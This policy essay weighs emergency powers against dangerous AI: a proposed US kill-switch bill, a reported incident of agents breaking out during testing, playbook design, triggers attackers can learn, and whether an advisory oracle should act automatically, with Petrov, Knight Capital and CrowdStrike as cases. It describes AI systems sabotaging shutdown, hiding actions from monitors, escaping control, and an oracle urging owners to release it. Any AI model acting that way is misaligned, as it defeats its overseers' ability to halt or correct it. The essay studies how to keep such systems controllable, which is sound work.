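The most detailed proposal about powers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The table compares its provisions with the seven parts.

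| Part | Provision in the bill |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, escapes control in other listed ways, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage |
| Evidence required | The Secretary of Homeland Security "determines" that this has happened; there is no stated standard of proof |
| Action | Anything from suspending accounts to a full shutdown |
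| Person empowered | The Secretary, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting two other officials |
| Limits | The order must be proportionate to the incident |
| Expiry | None |
| Review | The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days; the Secretary reports to Congress |

A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, so an appeal wouldn't delay it in an emergency. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, rather than officials, would carry out the order on its own servers and would have to keep the technical means to do so.

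The delays come earlier, because a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. In that time, a threat that doubles daily grows almost 33,000-fold. The Secretary could act sooner on other information, but might not have any. The order would also go only to the company that operates the AI. That would be enough if the AI were still on its developer's computers, as was the case at OpenAI in July, but it would do little about copies on rented or stolen machines elsewhere.

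The bill may not cover the kind of breach that prompted it, because it excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the agents broke out during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model. On 26 November the bill was still in committee. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that in September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

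Without such a law, officials have had to improvise. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes how the US government used an export-control order to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because it feared someone would turn them into weapons. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order worked quickly, but it cut off many people the government did not want to stop. If the government and Anthropic had rehearsed a playbook, they would have found this problem beforehand.

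In late 2026, a developer's staff can stop the models they run, but it is much less clear who may order a reluctant developer to do so, or order cloud companies to close thousands of accounts within the hour. Developers have been preparing privately. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are rehearsing scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, communications or power. If those plans need the cooperation of a power company that has never seen them, the company will have to check and approve them during the emergency.

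Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests handling action across borders through organisations that can act within their own mandates without waiting for states to agree. For instance, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, but it could not order anyone to disconnect a data centre.

### Gaps, learned triggers and stale plans

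An oracle that kept redrafting the playbooks could largely fix some of their weaknesses. One is that drafters will always miss some threats, partly because some failures are unknown until they happen. Stix and colleagues give the example of an early language model that explained the word "distribute" when someone asked it what an obscure string of letters meant. Another is that a plan can fail because one condition has changed. In the second half of the European exercises, a rival to FlowGPT appeared that anyone could download and run, so the officials lost the influence they had when dealing with a single developer.

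Drafters can cover more cases by getting individual actions approved instead of whole scenarios. Ten approved actions can be combined in 1,023 ways, but people have to examine only the ten. Some combinations will be harmful, for example if one action disconnects a network that another needs to deliver a patch. An oracle could find most of these conflicts in advance. It could also draft a new action within minutes of seeing something new, but people would have to approve it during the emergency. If drafters try to avoid this by planning for everything, the playbook leaves people nothing to decide and amounts to an agent.

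Intelligent opponents can learn the triggers. If a playbook starts when a program reaches 1,000 machines, an attacker can stay at 999 until everything is ready. The attacker can also trigger the playbook deliberately. In the $10 billion example, someone who could fake an alarm for a million dollars would cause ten thousand times that much damage without a real weapon. Changing the triggers often and keeping the exact numbers secret would make both tricks harder, and an oracle would be good at choosing signs that are difficult to fake. But secrecy weakens public control. Americans didn't see documents confirming Eisenhower's instructions until almost forty years after he approved them.

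Plans also go out of date. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes a 2016 American plan for major cyber incidents. The government published a draft update eight years later, in December 2024. Suppose a playbook depends on ten facts, such as who runs a network and which command isolates it, and each has a 1% chance of becoming false in any month. After a year, the chance that all ten are still true is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. If somebody corrects the playbook every month, that chance stays above 90%.

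An oracle could make those corrections daily, but the directors approved the old version. If they must review every change, they will fall behind or start signing without reading, but if they review none, the oracle can gradually turn an approved plan into one nobody would have approved. A sensible compromise is to let it update facts such as telephone numbers and lists of infected addresses, but require a new signature for any change to the trigger, the actions, the limits or the person empowered. The boundary won't always be clear. For example, adding a hospital's address to the list of machines to disconnect looks like a factual update, but it may matter more than anything else in the plan.

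### Powers that outlast the emergency

Redrafting helps least when people in office want to keep their emergency powers. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns that many American states define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Such a definition closes gaps in coverage but also makes abuse easier. A governor who declares an AI emergency under it could often suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

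Cato wants legislators to set the trigger, scope and duration of emergency powers in advance, because they set limits too late for COVID-19. During the pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend an emergency indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. By then governors had used the powers, and the argument over limits had become partisan.

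Under Cato's condition for a trigger, officials must have objective, verifiable findings, and a laboratory's internal warning is not enough without independent scrutiny. This protects people from a panicking or ambitious governor, but scrutiny takes time. The C/L rule offers a partial solution. A company's unverified warning could justify suspending a few accounts for an hour, while anything that closes businesses or restricts movement would need outside confirmation. This works only if the mild action slows the threat, and even an hour of scrutiny would be too long against a worm as fast as Slammer.

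An expiry date gives less protection if the person who holds the power can renew it. Under American federal law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it. Presidents extended the emergency declared over Iran in November 1979 every year for more than four decades. The nuclear instructions may have lasted in a similar way. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said some elements of advance authority still existed. Pennsylvania's rule is stronger because the governor needs somebody else's agreement to extend an emergency.

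An oracle could estimate each morning how likely the threat is to return, and an honest one would report when the emergency was over. The governor could still ignore it. She has an incentive to keep her emergency powers, since people will blame her if she gives them up and the threat comes back, but few will notice if she keeps them a month too long. She might also quote the oracle selectively, so legislators would need access to its full answers.

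*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments may not take dangerous AI seriously enough to plan for it until an emergency has happened. Legislators would then write the rules while voters were frightened and officials were asking for more power. An oracle could at least have a bill ready beforehand, with limits on officials' powers and an expiry date already in it.

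## Automatic execution and the pressure to let the oracle act

Even with the best playbook, a duty officer who has rehearsed for years, trusts the oracle and has full authority will still need perhaps a minute to read an alarm and press a button. That delay hardly matters against a threat that doubles daily, but a worm as fast as Slammer grows 133-fold in a minute, and the simulated flash worm would have finished spreading long before the minute was up. Threats this fast can be stopped after they appear only if a machine starts the response.

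### From approval to independent action

People can hand over that step gradually. Suppose an alerting oracle detects a worm that has infected 100 machines, and the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 seconds. The table uses illustrative delays to compare four ways of starting to block the worm's traffic.

| Who responds | Delay | Machines infected by then | Is the system still advice-only? |
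|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each move | 60 seconds | 13,300 | Yes, if people carry out the move |
| The oracle acts unless a person vetoes the move | 10 seconds | 226 | No |
| A narrow automatic filter, built to the oracle's design, acts alone | 0.1 seconds | 101 | The oracle is, but the defence as a whole isn't |
| The oracle acts alone | 0.1 seconds | 101 | No |

If the oracle carries out the moves a person approves, it is already a genie. Replacing approval with a veto saves the most time here, but the oracle must still wait for a possible veto before every move. A response with twenty moves in sequence would take 200 seconds, and by then the worm would have run out of targets.

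Replacing approval with a veto also means that a move goes ahead if the officer has fallen asleep, whereas requiring her approval would have stopped it. Even if she is awake, she can't check much in ten seconds. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the same change in American plans for robotic weapons. The operator would go from being "in the loop", giving each order to fire, to being "on the loop", supervising and intervening if something goes wrong.

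When an action is reversible, the officer can veto it afterwards. The machine blocks a connection immediately, and she has an hour to restore it, so she can think without giving the worm more time to spread. This would not work for deleting patient records, and even blocking a connection can do irreversible harm if a patient's monitor depends on it.

The filter and the oracle are equally fast in the table, but they would perform differently against an unfamiliar attack. The filter detects only the patterns its designers wrote into it. The oracle could invent a response in perhaps a second, but nobody would have examined that response beforehand. An oracle with standing authority to defend the network would be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, though with a narrower mandate than he had in mind.

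### Slowing a worm until people can decide

An automatic defence could slow a worm down and leave people to defeat it. A machine infected with Slammer tried roughly 4,000 addresses per second. A throttle that limited every vulnerable computer to one new address per second, which is enough for most ordinary work, would make the worm's doubling time about 4,000 times as long, raising it from 8.5 seconds to about nine and a half hours. People would then have time to check the oracle's advice, argue about it and act.

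Nearly every vulnerable machine would need the throttle. If a tenth of them lacked it, the worm could spread through those machines at a tenth of its original rate, doubling every 85 seconds. The throttle would also do little against a worm that spread slowly enough to stay below the limit.

The oracle could choose the limit and work out which machines need exceptions. The program might be 200 lines long, which an engineer could read in 15 minutes and test for months. A less reassuring version appears in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). One reader expected the owners of an oracle to face an army of robots built by somebody less cautious. Another imagined that the oracle would then give them 300,000 lines of code for an AI that acts, and warn them that they would lose unless they ran it quickly. At 1,000 lines an hour, reading the code would take 300 hours.

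A third commenter thought that any answer amounting to "run this code" risked letting the oracle out, but that forbidding such answers would leave it useful for less and less of the world. In Yudkowsky's dialogue between Alice and Bob, too, people who ask an oracle for a machine that acts can no longer claim that it only answers questions. This view seems right for the 300,000 lines but too strict for the 200-line throttle, because engineers can know what the throttle will do before they switch it on.

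### When a playbook becomes an agent

Suppose officials keep adding rules until the playbook covers every situation, and a machine carries out whatever it prescribes. AI researchers call a rule that assigns an action to every situation a policy, and write it as

**action = π(situation)**

An agent acts by following a policy, and the finished playbook would also be a policy. If the oracle wrote the playbook, the oracle has chosen every action in advance. Someone watching the network couldn't tell whether the oracle was responding live or a simpler machine was following the oracle's instructions.

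In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that an oracle whose answers have lasting effects on the world is already an agent. Its actions are pieces of text, so it has less control over events than an agent that can act directly. Much of that limit exists because people read the text and decide what to do, and that part disappears if a machine executes every answer.

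Defenders of playbooks can answer that nobody could inspect one that covered everything. Twenty yes-or-no signals can combine into about a million situations, and three hundred into about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A complete playbook would therefore have to be a program that works out its responses from general principles, and most people would call that an agent. A playbook that people can read has to leave most of the world out, as the throttle does by ignoring everything except the number of new addresses.

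A fixed program also behaves the same way in an attack as in an identical test, and its permitted actions limit the harm it can do. If the throttle goes wrong, connections slow down at a bad moment, and hospitals can rehearse for that. An agent free to choose might do something nobody had thought to rehearse for. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar distinction when they call existing missile defences automatic rather than autonomous, because these systems carry out pre-programmed sequences in a structured environment.

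This answer is convincing for the throttle but gets weaker as the rules accumulate. If engineers add twenty rules a year, after a decade they have 200 rules and 19,900 pairs that might interfere with each other. The answer fails if the oracle can change the rules by itself. An oracle that sends new rules every minute to a machine that installs them without human review is acting through that machine, even if its owners call it an adviser.

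### Why owners might release an oracle

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that owners would restrict an oracle to giving advice. They expected autonomous systems to increasingly dominate any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act quickly. High-frequency trading programs decide within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Investors with longer horizons also gain by being faster than their competitors, so financial firms would probably adopt most advances toward general AI. Once some competitors let machines make decisions, the others may have little choice but to do the same.

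Advice can also turn into control without anyone deciding that it should. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention robots that locate snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have learned to shoot wherever the robot points, giving the robot its own gun would change little. Owners might also release an oracle out of desperation, since someone losing a war may reasonably prefer a dangerous machine to near-certain death. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that oracles could be a useful stepping stone to safe agents but were not a solution by themselves, because owners could easily turn them into agents and many would want to.

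Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, reached a similar conclusion from Amdahl's law. A person who approves each trade limits how much a faster algorithm can help, so the temptation to remove her grows as the machine improves. If she takes time h and the machine takes time a, removing her speeds up the process by a factor of

**1 + h/a**

Removing the person from the process makes it twice as fast if she and the machine each take a minute, and 61 times as fast if she takes a minute and the machine takes a second.

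She may eventually make the results worse as well. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes decided many games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that agents will be better at thinking. An agent can choose not to act, so it can do anything a tool can do, and it can also decide which data to collect next. Suppose tracing a worm takes ten queries, each of which depends on the previous answer. If staff need an hour to approve and run each query, the oracle gets its last answer after ten hours, while an agent on the network might finish in seconds. This delay is a drawback of Karnofsky's design, in which people collect the data. But owners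 could let a machine read their logs without letting it change anything, so the argument supports read-only access, a much smaller concession than full autonomy.

Genewein and colleagues also think that slow, expensive human feedback creates pressure toward autonomy. They warn that systems that receive fewer corrections rely more on their own internal objectives and are therefore more likely to pursue goals in unintended ways. They accept that a superintelligence could in theory be an oracle or something like the Scientist AI, but they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous agents.

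The oracle might recommend its own release. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that must find the best plan using its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an owner asking how to stop a rival and being told, "You can't. Let me out. I can." An honest oracle would give this answer only if it were true, but a hostile one would give it even if it were false.

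The trading example is good evidence that speed pushes people out of decisions, but weaker evidence that this can't be prevented. A trading firm mostly risks its own money, and exchanges can halt all trading with circuit breakers. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change. Nuclear weapons involve high stakes, opponents and great time pressure, yet the United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use them. They can keep people in control partly because some weapons, such as those on submarines, should survive a first strike, so neither side has to fire within minutes. Hardening can likewise reduce the pressure to automate, since a hospital that can work for a day without its network has some of the same freedom to wait.

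### Petrov, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

The best-known example of a person improving on a machine's judgement is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

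Petrov was right to treat a report of only five missiles as a sign of a false alarm. Suppose half of all false alarms show only a few missiles, but only one real first strike in a hundred would start that way. A report of five missiles then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by fifty. The designers could have built this rule into the system, and a superintelligent oracle would surely have thought of it. The case is therefore weak evidence that people will judge better than an oracle, though it is decent evidence that designers leave out things that matter. Petrov also had a few minutes to think. His warning would have gone to other people before anyone fired, so nobody knows whether a different officer's report would have led to war.

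Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had nobody in Petrov's position. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth. On 1 August 2012, just 212 customer orders activated old code on that server, which kept buying and selling because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. It made four million trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The loss brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

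Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

Knight's case can be used to argue both for and against automation, because the program lost money quickly and people were slow to stop it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could halt trading. The firm's positions grew by about $2.5 million per second on average, so an automatic stop at the limit could have worked almost at once. Knight needed a second, much simpler automatic system that could only halt trading.

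CrowdStrike's failure is closer to the problem of civil defence, because a product meant to protect computers did the damage. CrowdStrike (2024) explained that security products are routinely updated so that they can adapt quickly to new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers an update to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The security software needed 21 inputs but received 20, a mismatch The Hacker News (2024) attributes to a validation failure. More than eight million computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

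CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had disabled about a hundred times as many machines as Slammer infected. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike could have sent the update to 1% of the computers first and waited an hour. About 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million. The harm from waiting depends on how fast the threat spreads. A threat that doubles daily grows by about 3% in an hour, while one like Slammer reaches nearly all its targets in that time. No such threat was spreading that morning, yet CrowdStrike sent an ordinary update as fast as it would in an emergency. An oracle would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but if every hospital automatically installed whatever it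 sent, one mistake could disable them all.

### Weighing a late defence against a harmful one

An automatic defence is worth having if it prevents more damage in an average year than it does. Let q be the yearly chance of an attack too fast for people, L the damage it would do, and s the share the defence would prevent. If the defence wrongly acts f times a year and does damage H each time, it is worthwhile if

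**q × s × L > f × H**

Suppose a group of hospitals expects one such attack every twenty years, with damage of $1 billion, and a filter would prevent 80% of it. The filter saves $40 million a year on average. If it also disconnects a hospital by mistake five times a year, at $2 million each time, those mistakes cost $10 million a year, and the filter is still clearly worth having.

The answer changes if one fault can affect every hospital at once. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion failure adds $50 million to the average yearly cost, which makes the filter worse than having no filter. The hospitals could reduce this risk by installing each new version in a tenth of them for a week before the others. If this limited any such failure to $500 million, the average cost would fall to $5 million a year and the filter would be worthwhile again. It would still respond to attacks in a tenth of a second,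 because only updates to the filter would be delayed. But a week's trial would miss a fault that appeared only during a real attack.

The case for automatic execution applies mainly to attacks that spread within minutes. For slower threats, there is little reason to take the risk. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows by 26% while officials spend a day deciding whether to close schools. That delay does serious harm, but probably less than letting a machine close schools by mistake. A rogue AI that doubles every two weeks grows by only 5% in a day.

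For those attacks, the two sides could agree on quite a lot. People who worry most about a late defence would insist that a machine be able to slow or block traffic without approval, but they could leave slower and more drastic measures to officials. People who worry most about automatic damage could accept this if engineers had read the program, it exempted intensive care, each block expired after ten minutes unless an officer extended it, and any change to the rules required a signature. They would still refuse to let a machine delete records, shut down a power grid or fire weapons on its own.

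They would disagree about an attacker that changes its methods every minute. A fixed filter might soon be useless, and officers couldn't approve replacements quickly enough. As a compromise, the oracle could choose one of 32 approved, reversible actions each minute for an hour, with a machine carrying out its choices. The oracle would then be an agent, though a tightly restricted one. Officials could examine all 32 actions but not every possible sequence, so they could set limits that apply to every sequence, such as never disconnecting more than a tenth of the machines at once, and have a separate, simpler program enforce them.
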